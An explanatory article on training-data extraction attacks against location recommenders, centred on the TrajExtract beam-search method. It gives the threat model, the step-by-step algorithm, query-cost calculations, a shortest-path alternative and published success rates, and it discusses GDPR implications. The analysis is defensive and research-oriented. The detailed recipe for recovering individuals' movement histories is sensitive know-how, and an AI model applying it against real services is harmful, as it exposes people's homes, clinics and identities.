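# Recovering Users' Past Sequences from Black-Box Recommenders by Beam Search

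## What do sequence recommenders learn from their users, and how can it leak?

A recommender system suggests things a person may want next, such as a restaurant, a film or a pair of boots. A sequence recommender bases its suggestions on the order of the person's past actions. It takes a list of one user's actions, oldest first, and scores every item the user could choose next. Location services use such models to suggest points of interest (POIs), such as shops, bars or stations. *Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) names Yelp and Google Maps among the services that have adopted them.

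A sequence recommender learns what tends to follow what from the histories of real people, and training can leave traces of those histories in the model. Someone with black-box access, who can send queries and read the answers but can't see the model's weights or training data, can sometimes reconstruct a user's past sequence. The usual method is beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps the most likely ones. Cai and colleagues presented such an attack on location recommenders at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2024, and location data remains the best-studied case.

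### One user's day as a prediction exercise

The main model they attacked comes from *GETNext* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2022). It learns from check-ins, each of which records a user, a place and a time. Its designers split each user's check-ins into trajectories, which are ordered lists of the places visited within 24 hours.

Suppose that user 417, an invented example, checks in at a coffee shop at 8:10, an office building at 8:45, a clinic at 17:30 and a block of flats at 18:40. That day gives the model three training examples. It must predict the office from the coffee shop, the clinic from the coffee shop and the office, and the flats from all three earlier places. Each input consists of the user's ID, the places visited so far and the check-in times, which Cai and colleagues rescale so that midnight is 0 and noon is 0.5.

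The output is a list of raw scores, or logits, one for every place the model knows. In the New York data from the check-in service Foursquare that Cai and colleagues used, each query returns 4,556 of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zⱼ is the score of place j, and the sum runs over all places. The highest-scoring place becomes the first recommendation. On these data, GETNext ranked the true next place first 34% of the time and in its top ten 71% of the time.

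Training compares the probabilities with what the user actually did, by means of the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(true next place)

A model that spread its bets evenly over 4,556 places would incur a loss of 8.4 on the clinic visit, using natural logarithms. If it gave the clinic a 2% chance, the loss would be 3.9; at 50% it would be 0.7. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to bring down the average loss over all users' exercises. (GETNext adds terms for the time and category of the next visit, which do not affect the argument here.)

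### Why the loss can store a personal visit

That formula doesn't distinguish a habit that thousands of people share from a visit that one person made once. Differentiating it shows that training pushes the score of the true place up in proportion to 1 − p, and pushes every other place's score down in proportion to that place's own probability. An office visit to which the model already assigns a 90% probability produces a push of only 0.1, while a clinic visit assigned a one-in-a-thousand probability produces a push of 0.999. The upward pushes continue on each pass through the data until the model assigns the clinic a high probability. Cai and colleagues trained their models for 200 passes by default.

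Training can store a user's visit only if the model has somewhere to put it, and GETNext does. It builds a map of how all users together move between places, which captures the common traffic, but it also learns a separate vector of 128 numbers for each user from that user's own history. In the New York data of Yang and colleagues, the average user had about 97 check-ins. Comparing these counts doesn't prove that the vector stores the check-ins, but it suggests that space is not the constraint. The shared weights can learn a step that many people take, such as going from the coffee shop to the office. But if only user 417 goes on to the clinic, an obvious way to lower the loss is to tie the clinic to that user's ID.

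Personalisation requires some of this because, as Cai and colleagues observe, the same sequence of places can lead different users to different next places, so the model has to learn individual habits from rather few records. To test the effect, they chose ten users and queried the model about each of them from 100 random places. The model returned the user's most visited place in 32.5% of queries, though these places made up only 18.7% of those users' data. They take this as a sign that the model "overlearns" favourite places. The sample is small, and part of the gap could arise because a model that always returns its best guess will name a favourite more often than the user goes there. Whatever the cause, returning a user's favourite place reveals something personal about them.

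### Memorisation is not the same as overfitting

Memorisation means that a model retains particular training examples as well as the general patterns it needs for prediction. A model overfits when more training keeps improving its average results on the training data but worsens them on unseen data. Memorisation is not simply a symptom of overfitting, so stopping training at the right moment to avoid overfitting won't necessarily prevent it.

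*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a language model can memorize a secret that appears in only one sentence of its training data. The researchers added a sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on the text. The model had about 600,000 parameters, far too few to memorize all of the text, and they stopped training when its loss on unseen text reached its minimum. Given the words before the number and its first two to four digits, the model completed the rest.

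Later work found the same pattern in movement data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) trained a simple recurrent network on 2,000 three-day trajectories from each of three public datasets, then compared each training trajectory with unseen trajectories of similar shape. In phone records from Shenzhen, the model gave over 99% of the training trajectories a higher probability than the average for their unseen counterparts. In Shanghai, it did so for 87%. Kouam et al. used held-out data to decide when to stop training, so overfitting does not explain these results. The percentages may not hold for a commercial service, which would train on far more than 2,000 trajectories.

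Cai and colleagues tracked their attacks over the course of training. Recovery of whole trajectories kept improving as the model became more overfitted, but recovery of a user's most visited place peaked earlier, around the point where the model fitted best. Their explanation is that a favourite place is closer to a general rule about the user, whereas an exact trajectory has to come from the particular training example.

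A language model doesn't need to memorize anyone's social security number to do its job, so a model that outputs one has clearly memorized something unnecessary. Kouam and colleagues point out that movement data lacks this clear distinction between necessary and unnecessary memorization, because the commute that makes a prediction accurate may also be what the user wants to keep private.

Research on shopping recommenders uses the word "memorisation" more loosely. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, apply it to any test case in which the step from the last item to the next appears in any user's training data. On Amazon data for sports goods, SASRec, a standard sequence recommender, scored 0.28 on such cases and 0.013 on cases that required it to combine or infer steps, on a scale where 1 means the true item is always ranked first. Kim,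 Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, found that recommenders built on large language models rely on previously seen steps even more than TIGER, a recommender without a pretrained language model. Regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not remove this reliance.

Both studies show that next-item models rely heavily on transitions in their training data, which an attacker chains together to recover a user's sequence. They don't show that a model stored one person's record, because a transition that hundreds of shoppers made, such as from a tent to a sleeping bag, doesn't reveal any one shopper's history.

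### Extraction and its neighbours

Training-data extraction means reconstructing training examples from a model's outputs. The attacker starts without the example and ends up with it. Three other attacks are easy to confuse with it:

- Membership inference starts from an example that the attacker already holds, such as a complete day of user 417's, and asks only whether it was in the training data.
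- Model extraction copies the model instead of the data, by training a surrogate model on the original's answers; according to *LLM4MEA* (2025), researchers have explored this far less for recommenders than for image and text classifiers.
- Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to the inputs behind them, and Kouam and colleagues cite a 2021 attack of this type that reconstructed parts of users' trajectories from personalised predictors.

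Extraction and membership inference overlap. As Kouam and colleagues note, both exploit the unusually high likelihood that a model gives to data it has memorised. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) warns that a score meant to reveal membership may reflect only the ordinary generalisation of a user's preferences. The same doubt applies to an extracted sequence, since a model can correctly guess a regular commute without having memorised it.

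Cai and colleagues built two extraction attacks and two membership attacks. TrajExtract takes a target user, a first place and a length, and returns candidate trajectories, which are lists of places. LocExtract tries to find the user's most visited place. One membership attack tests whether a single user-place pair was in the training data, and the other tests a complete trajectory.

### Who could carry it out

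A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and can do. In Cai and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can query the recommender with a chosen user's ID and read the full vector of scores it returns. Including the ID makes the scores reflect what the model has learned about that user. The attacker can apply softmax to the full vector to get the probability of any next place, including places ranked too low to appear on a screen. Many services return only a ranked list, so this attacker sees much more than an ordinary app shows. For TrajExtract, the attacker also knows one place the target visited, either from watching the person or from running LocExtract first.

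Cai and colleagues give two scenarios in which someone might have this access. In the commercial one, a location company such as Foursquare or Yelp lets a business partner query its model through an API (a programming interface), perhaps for personalised advertising, and the partner abuses that access. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves on public data and left real services such as Google Maps to future work. Their experiments don't show that any company gives partners an interface that accepts any user's ID and returns every score.

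In the other scenario, the attacker is a malicious insider. The company deletes its location data when the retention period expires but keeps the model, which the insider then queries. The strong assumptions about access are easier to accept here, because an insider may not have to go through a restricted public interface.

This second case matters legally because deletion should put the data out of reach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the EU body that promotes consistent application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, it takes the view that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly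 from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

If a recommender fails that test, the company still holds personal data in the model even after emptying its database, and the GDPR still applies to the model. Cai and colleagues say more cautiously that such a company "may violate" the regulation. The EDPB leaves national regulators to assess each model case by case, and it cites research on training-data extraction as evidence that the risk is real for some models. A working attack on a recommender would therefore affect whether its owner can call it anonymous.

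Recommenders that hold a vector for each user look especially exposed. The EDPB's opinion says that a model built to provide personal data about people in its training set cannot be anonymous. Its examples are a model that imitates one individual's voice and a model that answers questions about a specific person. A model that takes a user's ID and predicts where that user will go is arguably close to the second example. The prediction may be wrong, but the opinion expressly covers inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically.

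### What a recovered trajectory gives away

Kouam and colleagues describe an attacker who knows where a commuter works and enters that place into a model trained on GPS traces. The model continues the sequence with the places the person usually goes after work, which may include a home address or a medical clinic. Someone who had only seen user 417 buy coffee could learn the person's employer, clinic and home. Cai and colleagues add that the types of places on a journey can reveal its purpose, and that a person's most visited place may reveal their work address and, through it, their identity.

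Replacing names with numbers is weak protection. Movement traces identify people even under pseudonyms, as Kouam and colleagues note, citing earlier research, so an attacker who recovers the trajectory of "user 417" may also find out who that is. The attacker doesn't need the entire day, because home and work locations together can be enough to identify someone. If a model has learned to link the two, anyone who knows one can use the model to recover the other.

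The precision of the exposure depends on the data. A check-in names a venue, so a leaked check-in can reveal which clinic someone visited, but only if they logged the visit. The datasets that Kouam and colleagues used record people's locations day and night in half-hour steps, but only by phone mast or 500-metre square. Their study defines "home" as the most frequent location between 23:00 and 6:00. An attacker who extracted it would learn the neighbourhood where someone sleeps, but not the exact address.

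## How does beam search rebuild a user's sequence from likelihood scores?

GETNext and similar models predict only the next place a user will visit, so an attacker who wants a whole day of visits has to assemble it from many predictions. TrajExtract (Cai et al., 2023, revised 2024) searches for the sequence of places with the highest probability under the model for the target user. The search is feasible because the attacker can score a sequence before it is complete.

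### Scoring a sequence one step at a time

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of several events in a row is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. User 417's invented day ran from a coffee shop to an office, a clinic and a block of flats. If the attacker already knows about the coffee shop, the rule gives:

Pr(office, clinic, flats | coffee shop) = Pr(office | coffee shop) × Pr(clinic | coffee shop, office) × Pr(flats | coffee shop, office, clinic)

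One query supplies each factor: the attacker sends the user's ID and the places so far, and softmax turns the reply into probabilities. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | u, x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n − 1

Here u is the user's ID, x₀ is the starting place and n is the number of places, including the start. A lower total means a more likely sequence, and a total of 0 would mean that the model gave every step a probability of 1.

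Each term has the same form as GETNext's training loss on one exercise. If the check-in times are right, the log-perplexity of user 417's day is the sum of the model's losses on that day's three exercises, which GETNext was trained to reduce. Cai and colleagues therefore search for low totals, although a low total alone doesn't prove memorisation.

The attacker's total is also approximate, because the attacker doesn't know when the user checked in. TrajExtract assigns the same time to every place, noon by default.

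The attacker has to convert the raw scores to probabilities before adding anything up. If a model added 10 to every raw score in one reply, the probabilities would stay the same, but a running total of raw scores would change. Softmax removes this arbitrary offset, so the attacker can compare replies to different queries.

No probability exceeds 1, so each step adds zero or a positive amount to the total. Growing longer therefore never improves a sequence's score, and a comparison between a three-place and a five-place sequence would favour the shorter one just for being shorter. TrajExtract avoids this problem by fixing the length in advance. All its final candidates have n places, so dividing by length would not change their order. The attacker has to choose n because GETNext scores only places and has no output that means "the day ends here".

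### Why not score every sequence?

With 4,556 places and three unknown steps, there are 4,556³ possible sequences, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁰. Each reply includes scores for every possible next place, so the attacker can score all the sequences with about 20.8 million queries: one for the starting place, 4,556 for the two-place sequences and 4,556² for the three-place sequences.

At an assumed rate of 1,000 queries a second, that would take just under six hours for one user. An insider with a copy of the model might accept that wait. But each further unknown place multiplies the work by about 4,556, so a five-place sequence would take about three years at the same rate. These figures cover only the places in one dataset from one city. Carlini and colleagues met the same obstacle with text in 2018, when they estimated that checking all 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers against a language model would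 take 4,100 years on a single commodity graphics processor.

Scoring every possible sequence would put almost all of the effort into sequences with negligible probability. Greedy search uses the fewest queries, only three for a four-place sequence, because it picks the most likely place at each step and never revisits a choice. However, one wrong choice at the start spoils the rest of the sequence.

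Beam search keeps several partial sequences, a compromise between keeping only one and keeping all of them. The method predates neural recommenders. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Lowerre in 1976.

### TrajExtract line by line

Besides the target's ID, the starting place and the length n, the attacker sets a query time and the beam width β, which is the number of partial sequences to keep. By default, Cai and colleagues use four places, noon and a beam width of 50. The algorithm then runs as follows:

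1. **Initialise.** Fill the beam with β copies of the starting place, each with the query time attached.
2. **Query.** Send each sequence in the beam to the model with the user's ID, and turn the returned scores into probabilities.
3. **Extend.** Append every possible next place to every sequence, and add the negative log probability of the new step to the running total. A full beam of 50 produces 50 × 4,556 = 227,800 extended sequences.
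4. **Prune.** Keep the β extended sequences with the lowest totals.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until the sequences have n places. Four places take three rounds.
6. **Return** the β surviving sequences, without the times.

The pseudocode for the pruning step is slightly ambiguous. It keeps the best sequences "from the query output and current beam", which could mean that the new sequences are ranked together with the shorter ones they extend. The shorter ones would tend to rank higher, because their likelihood has been reduced over fewer steps, and the search would stall. The written description of the algorithm makes clear that only the newly extended sequences are ranked.

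### A worked example

Suppose an attacker knows that a user starts from home, H, and wants to recover the user's next three places. The model gives place A a probability of 0.5, place B 0.4, and all other places a combined 0.1.

After A, the most likely next place is E, with probability 0.35, and after E it is F, with probability 0.4. The probability of H–A–E–F is 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.07, and no other route through A has a higher probability.

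The user's real day, which the model has memorised, was H–B–C–D. The model gives B a probability of 0.4 after H, C a probability of 0.9 after H and B, and D a probability of 0.9 after H, B and C. Multiplying these gives the sequence a likelihood of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

The table follows a greedy search and a beam of two, with log-perplexities (in natural logarithms) in brackets.

| Round | Greedy search keeps | A beam of two keeps |
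|---|---|---|
| 1 | H–A (0.69) | H–A (0.69) and H–B (0.92) |
| 2 | H–A–E (1.74) | H–B–C (1.02) and H–A–E (1.74) |
| 3 | H–A–E–F (2.66) | H–B–C–D (1.13) and H–A–E–F (2.66) |

Greedy search chooses A because it looks better after one step, so it never sends the model a query containing B. The beam of two also ranks A first in round 1 but keeps B as a second option. In round 2, the memorised route through B adds only 0.11 to its total while the route through A adds 1.05, and the order reverses. The memorised day has a final log-perplexity of 1.13, compared with 2.66 for the sequence that greedy search returns, so it is 4.6 times as likely.

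Greedy search can also miss the most likely sequence in a real model. Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a language model's training text, then computed the log-perplexity of the sentence with each of the 10⁹ nine-digit numbers in that position. The added number was the most likely, about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. But the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a greedy search would have gone wrong immediately. A beam search could also have missed the number if too many other beginnings had scored better than the right one.

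### The duplicate problem

If nothing merges the β identical copies in TrajExtract's first step, duplicates can fill the beam. With a beam of two, the first round would start from two copies of H. Each would produce H–A at 0.69 and H–B at 0.92, so the two best entries in the pool would both be H–A, and pruning would discard both copies of H–B.

The same thing would happen in every later round, at any beam width, so the attacker would do β times the work of a greedy search and get β copies of the greedy answer, unless several continuations tied. To prevent this, an implementation has to start from a single copy or remove duplicates before pruning.

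The pseudocode includes neither precaution. The software behind the published results presumably uses one, because the measured success rate rises when the attacker gets three or five guesses instead of one, and extra guesses can't help if they are all the same. Cooper and colleagues describe a beam search for language models that avoids the problem by starting with a single prompt, whose score is 0, and expanding the beam to its full width in the first round.

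Merging exact duplicates doesn't guarantee variety. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the sequences ranked just below the planted number were nearly all small variants of it, such as 281265117 and 281265011. A location attack may likewise return many versions of one day that differ only in the last stop, so fifty candidates would amount to far fewer than fifty independent guesses. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that beam search tends to produce repetitive output that resembles the training data. This is a known fault in story writing, but they count it as an advantage here because the attacker wants the training data.

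### Why return more than one sequence?

The user's real sequence may not be the most likely one. Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and examined the probabilities of different continuations. The book's exact words had a probability of 14.3%, while a slightly different wording, which was also the greedy choice, had 14.8%. A search that returned only the most likely sequence would have produced the wrong text, even though the model had plainly memorised the passage. Similarly, if a user usually goes home after the gym but once went to a clinic, such a search could return the trip home instead.

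The attacker can return extra candidates without making more queries. When the last replies arrive, the attacker has scores for up to β × 4,556 complete sequences, and TrajExtract's final prune discards most of them. Cooper and colleagues skip the final prune in their algorithm and keep every candidate from the last round. An attacker on a recommender could do the same, although a longer list is useful only to someone who can check the candidates against other information.

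### Computation and queries are separate costs

Cai and colleagues give the time and memory that TrajExtract needs as O(|L| × n × β), where |L| is the number of places. This means that the number of scores the attacker has to process grows roughly in proportion to each of the three numbers. With the default settings and no duplicates, the first round produces 4,556 scores and the other two produce 227,800 each, for a total of about 460,000. An ordinary laptop can add up and sort that many numbers in less than a second.

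At most β extensions of any one sequence can survive a prune, so the attacker can safely discard all but the β likeliest places in each reply before pooling the replies. For a beam of 50, this cuts the pool from 227,800 sequences to 2,500.

Queries are a separate matter, and they are more likely to limit an outsider, because a service can charge for them, cap them or notice them. Because each reply covers every place, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of places at all. The first round needs one query, since there is only one distinct starting sequence. Each of the remaining n − 2 rounds needs one query for every sequence in the beam. The total is:

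queries = 1 + (n − 2)β

For a four-place sequence, a beam of 10 needs 21 queries and the default beam of 50 needs 101. Running the default attack once on each of the 1,070 users in the New York Foursquare data would take about 108,000 queries. The attacker can send all the queries in a round at once because none depends on another's result. If the interface accepts batches, an attack on one user therefore takes only three exchanges with the model.

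Cai and colleagues report a much higher figure. They write that a beam of 10 requires "only 1000 queries" to extract a trajectory of four places, but they don't explain the number. Even querying all ten identical copies in the first round would bring the total to only 30. One thousand is 10³, the number of complete sequences there would be after three rounds if every sequence produced ten successors in each round and none were pruned. But even that search would need only 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 queries. Cai and colleagues may be counting something other than calls to the model.

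The difference matters to a company setting a query limit. A cap of 100 queries per user would stop an attack that needs 1,000 but would allow four complete searches of 21 queries each. Based on the algorithm as described, planning for the lower count is safer.

### A search that cannot miss the best sequence

With different first-round probabilities, the search in the worked example could have dropped B. Suppose the model gave A a probability of 0.5, another place G 0.3 and B 0.2, with the steps after B unchanged. The memorised day would then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. If no route through G exceeded 0.05, the memorised day would still be the most likely sequence by a wide margin. But a beam of two would keep A and G in the first round and permanently drop B. Cooper and colleagues make the general point that a sequence must have a competitive running total at every step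 to survive.

Carlini and colleagues had already described a search without this weakness in the 2018 preprint of *The Secret Sharer*. Greedy and beam search could both complete their planted social security number from its first digits, but to recover secrets whose beginnings look unlikely, they adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

All possible sequences form a tree that starts at the root. Each branch adds one item, and its length is the negative log probability of that item. The length of the path from the root to a complete sequence therefore equals the sequence's log-perplexity, so the shortest path leads to the most likely sequence.

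The search keeps a queue of partial sequences ordered by their running totals. It repeatedly removes the one with the lowest total, queries the model about it, and puts all its extensions back into the queue. It stops when the sequence it removes is already complete. On the original worked example, with B at 0.4, the search goes like this:

1. Remove H and query it. H–A enters the queue at 0.69 and H–B at 0.92. Everything else enters at 2.30 or more.
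2. Remove H–A, which has the lowest total, and query it. Its best extension, H–A–E, enters at 1.74.
3. Remove H–B and query it. H–B–C enters at 1.02.
4. Remove H–B–C and query it. H–B–C–D enters at 1.13.
5. Remove H–B–C–D. It has four places, so the search stops and returns it.

This takes four queries, while the beam of two takes five. The search can skip the query for what follows H–A–E because its total is already higher than that of the finished sequence.

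The guarantee holds because no step can lower a total. When a complete sequence reaches the front of the queue, every other entry already has a total at least as high, so no undiscovered sequence can be likelier. This is true only if the search stops when a complete sequence comes out of the queue, not when one first goes in.

In the altered example, B is in the queue at 1.61. The search has to examine B before it can accept H–A–E–F at 2.66, so it finds the memorised day. If the attacker lets the search continue, it produces more complete sequences in order of log-perplexity, which would also deal with cases like the *Gatsby* passage.

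The drawback is that the attacker can't know in advance how long the search will take. Carlini and colleagues note that it may have to examine every partial sequence in the worst case, when all sequences are equally likely. For four places in the New York data, that means the full 20.8 million queries.

The search may need many queries when even the most likely complete sequence has a low probability. If that probability is p, the search only queries partial sequences with a probability of at least p. The probabilities of all possible sequences of a given length add up to 1, so at most 1/p of them can be that likely. The search therefore needs at most 1 + (n − 2)/p queries for a day with n places. A four-place day with a probability of 1% takes at most 201 queries, and one with a probability of one in a million could take up to about two million.

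The same reasoning gives beam search a weaker guarantee. If a complete sequence has a probability of at least 1/β, so does each of its partial versions. At most β sequences of the same length can have a probability that high, so they all fit in a beam with β places. With duplicates removed, a beam of 50 therefore can't miss a sequence to which the model gives a probability of 2% or more. This also lets the attacker check the result, because if the best sequence returned has a probability of at least 2%, no likelier one exists. Below that level, beam search may still find the best sequence, but this isn't guaranteed.

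Carlini and colleagues compared their shortest-path search with checking every possibility, not with beam search. For a nine-digit number that the model had fully memorised, their search took about 10⁵ queries instead of 10⁹. They also ran it on models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, where the secrets were real, not planted, and recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number. Each run took a few hours on local hardware, and they caution that an attack on a remote service would take longer.

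To run at a practical speed, the search removes many partial sequences from the queue at once, because a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of inputs in about the time it takes to evaluate one. This cut the running time by a factor of 50 to 500, but it means the first complete sequence found may not be the best. The search therefore continues for as many rounds as it took to find that sequence, then returns the best one found so far. The extra rounds make it less likely, but still possible, that the search misses the best sequence.

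Cai and colleagues report results only for beam search, so it is unclear whether beam search or shortest-path search would recover more trajectories from a location recommender with the same number of queries. Shortest-path search should do well on days the model has strongly memorised, because it can stop early. Beam search uses a fixed number of queries and can send them in batches, which suits an attacker who pays for each query or has to stay under a limit.

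## How often has the attack recovered real training sequences?

In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, published in August 2024, TrajExtract's first answer was a real training sequence for 0.2% to 7.7% of targets, depending on the model and data. When the attack could give five answers, the range was 0.6% to 20.1%.

### Two sets of New York check-ins

Both datasets record check-ins in New York City. Before filtering, the Foursquare data had 76,481 check-ins from April 2012 to February 2013, and the data from Gowalla, a location-based social network, had 35,674 from February 2009 to October 2010. Cai and colleagues removed places and users that appeared fewer than ten times, split each user's history into 24-hour trajectories, and dropped trajectories with only one check-in.

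The filter left 1,070 Foursquare users with 17,700 trajectories across 4,556 places, and 1,419 Gowalla users with 7,256 trajectories across 2,559 places. The average user had about 60 check-ins on Foursquare and 23 on Gowalla. A clinic with nine check-ins would have been excluded, so the experiment couldn't test whether the attack can find visits to the rarest places.

The researchers used 80% of the trajectories for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They attacked three kinds of model:

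- GETNext, which uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models
- LSTPM, a recurrent network that models a user's long-term and short-term preferences separately
- a plain recurrent neural network (RNN), a common baseline

All results are averages over five random seeds. The attack ran with its default settings of four places, a beam width of 50 and noon as the time of every visit.

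### What counts as a success

Each target is a pair of one user and one first location. The attack succeeds on a pair if at least one of its k best outputs exactly matches a location sequence in the training data. The top-k attack success rate is the fraction of pairs on which the attack succeeds.

For user 417 and the coffee shop, "coffee shop, office, clinic, flats" would count as a success, but "coffee shop, office, clinic, gym" would count as a failure even though it reveals the clinic. The rate therefore misses partial leaks, some of which could be serious. It is also a percentage of pairs rather than users, and a user with ten different first places contributes ten pairs, so a rate of 7.7% doesn't mean that the attack exposed 7.7% of users.

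The table gives the success rates, as percentages, of TrajExtract and of LocExtract, the simpler attack that looks for a user's most visited place. LocExtract queries the model about a user from 50 random places, averages the scores and returns the places with the highest averages. Its success rate is a share of users.

| Data | Model | Next-place accuracy (top 1 / top 10) | Sequence, 1 guess | 3 guesses | 5 guesses | Favourite place, 1 guess | 3 guesses | 5 guesses |
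|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | GETNext | 34 / 71 | 7.7 | 15.7 | 20.1 | 33.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Foursquare | LSTPM | 25 / 67 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 53.1 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Foursquare | RNN | 24 / 68 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Gowalla | GETNext | 16 / 48 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| Gowalla | LSTPM | 15 / 39 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Gowalla | RNN | 10 / 26 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

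Favourite places leaked far more often than sequences. Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the models are built to predict one place, while TrajExtract needs several correct predictions in a row.

The attack was most successful against GETNext on Foursquare, but even there the first sequence returned was wrong for 92% of pairs. About 20% of the five-sequence lists contained a real sequence, but an attacker can't tell from the success rate which lists those are or which of their sequences are real.

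### Are these rates high?

Cai and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which is a very weak baseline. Someone who picks three places at random from 4,556 has one chance in 95 billion of naming a particular sequence, so a success rate of 7.7% is about seven billion times better. But a random guesser ignores everything that makes movement predictable, such as people's tendency to visit popular places, nearby places and places they have been to before. Anyone with a rough idea of these habits would also beat random guessing by a huge margin.

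The models' own accuracy provides a more demanding baseline. If GETNext had its usual 34% chance of being right at each of three steps on Foursquare, it would get all three right 0.34³ = 3.9% of the time without having memorised anything about the day in question. The attack's rate was 7.7%, about twice as high. For LSTPM, the attack's rate was 2.5%, compared with a baseline of 1.6%, and for the RNN it was 5.9%, compared with 1.4%. On Gowalla, the attack's rates were two to three times the baseline.

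This comparison is rough. The three steps aren't independent. Not knowing the real check-in times makes the attacker's task harder than ordinary prediction, but a user may have several training sequences that begin at the same place, and a match with any of them counts. Still, the calculation suggests that ordinary predictive skill could account for much of the success rate. To separate it from memorisation, researchers would have to run the same search on a model that had never seen the target's data.

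Another difficulty is that many days must have been too short to match, since the attack always returned four places and the average Foursquare trajectory had only 3.63. Longer days may have supplied extra targets, because Cai and colleagues list parts of sequences among the information that the attack exposes. Their definition of success doesn't specify whether the total includes pairs for which no four-place match exists. If it does, the published rates understate the attack's success on pairs where a match was possible. For example, if half of the GETNext pairs had no possible match, the 7.7% success rate would become 15.4% for the rest.

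The rates also come from research models trained on check-ins that are more than a decade old. A live service could leak less if it has many more places to choose from or trains for fewer than 200 passes, but it could leak more if it holds years of automatic location records for each user instead of about 60 voluntary check-ins.

### An earlier attack that worked backwards

TrajExtract starts with an early place and predicts the later ones. Three years earlier, Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021) had tried the reverse in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, starting with a later place and inferring where the person had been before.

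The target was a personalised model, which serves only one person. A service provider trains a general model on many users, and each new user's phone then adapts a copy to that user's own history, which never leaves the phone. The provider, who is the attacker in this threat model, can query the adapted model and see its probabilities for every place.

Atrey and colleagues used Wi-Fi logs from a university campus, collected between September and November 2019. The logs showed which of about 150 buildings each student was in. They kept only students who lived on campus, trained the general model on 200 of them, and built personalised models for another 100. Each model takes the building, arrival time, duration and day of the week of two consecutive visits and predicts the building of the third.

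Suppose that the attacker knows a student's third building was the library and wants to find the second. The attacker puts each candidate building into the model's input, notes the probability that the model then gives to the library, and weights it by how often the student visits the candidate. In symbols:

score(earlier place) = Pr(library | earlier place) × Pr(earlier place)

The candidate with the highest score is the best guess. This method uses Bayes' rule to infer past visits from predictions of future ones. Because only one or two visits are unknown, the attacker can try every possibility and doesn't need beam search.

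The slow part is that the attacker must also try different arrival times and durations. Atrey and colleagues compared three ways of searching:

| Search method | Time for 100 users | Correct building among top 3 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | 82.2 hours | 79.6% |
| Gradient descent | 6.3 hours | under 16% |
| Time-based search | 41 minutes | 77.6% |

Gradient descent starts from a candidate input and adjusts it in small steps to make the known building more likely. The researchers suspect it did badly because there are many buildings and no meaningful halfway point between two of them. The time-based search assumes that one visit begins when the previous one ends, so the attacker can calculate an arrival time instead of guessing it. It also skips any building whose predicted probability never reaches 1% in a few trial queries.

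They tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. One knew the first and third visits and tried to recover the second. Another knew the second and third and tried to recover the first. The last knew only the third building and did about as well as the others.

The 78% success rate is much higher than Cai and colleagues' 20%, but the tasks are too different to compare the privacy risks directly. Here the attack has to identify one building out of about 150, while TrajExtract has to identify three places in a row out of thousands. When Atrey and colleagues tried to identify one of 2,956 Wi-Fi access points instead of a building, the attack leaked less.

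The main results also assume that the attacker knows exactly how often the student visits each building. Rough estimates reduced the success rate by only 5–10%, but the attack was clearly less effective without any frequencies. The researchers didn't compare the attack with guessing from the frequencies alone, without access to the model. Students who live on campus spend much of their time in one or two buildings, so such guesses might have done quite well, and it is unclear how much of the 78% comes from the model.

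### A follow-up in 2026

Kouam and colleagues also used beam search in their 2026 audit. In one test, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and searches for the rest with a beam width of five. The trajectory records one location every half-hour, so even an attacker who knows a full day has to recover 96 more locations, compared with three in Cai and colleagues' experiment. However, many of those locations are repeats. For example, a person at home from midnight to six produces twelve identical entries.

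The audit reports its results as ranks instead of success rates. If the model gives 999 other continuations a higher probability than the real one, the real one has a rank of 1,000, and an attacker who tried continuations from most to least likely would need 1,000 attempts to reach it. The charts show how these ranks vary with memorisation, but not how often the search returned a real trajectory, so they can't confirm or correct the percentages from 2024.

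In the Shanghai data, trajectories that the model had memorised more strongly were usually easier to recover, as their real continuations ranked better. The pattern was weaker in the Shenzhen data, where strongly and weakly memorised trajectories overlapped. In another test, the attacker knew a user's home and tried to find their workplace. Memorisation again helped in Shanghai, but made little difference in the other two datasets.

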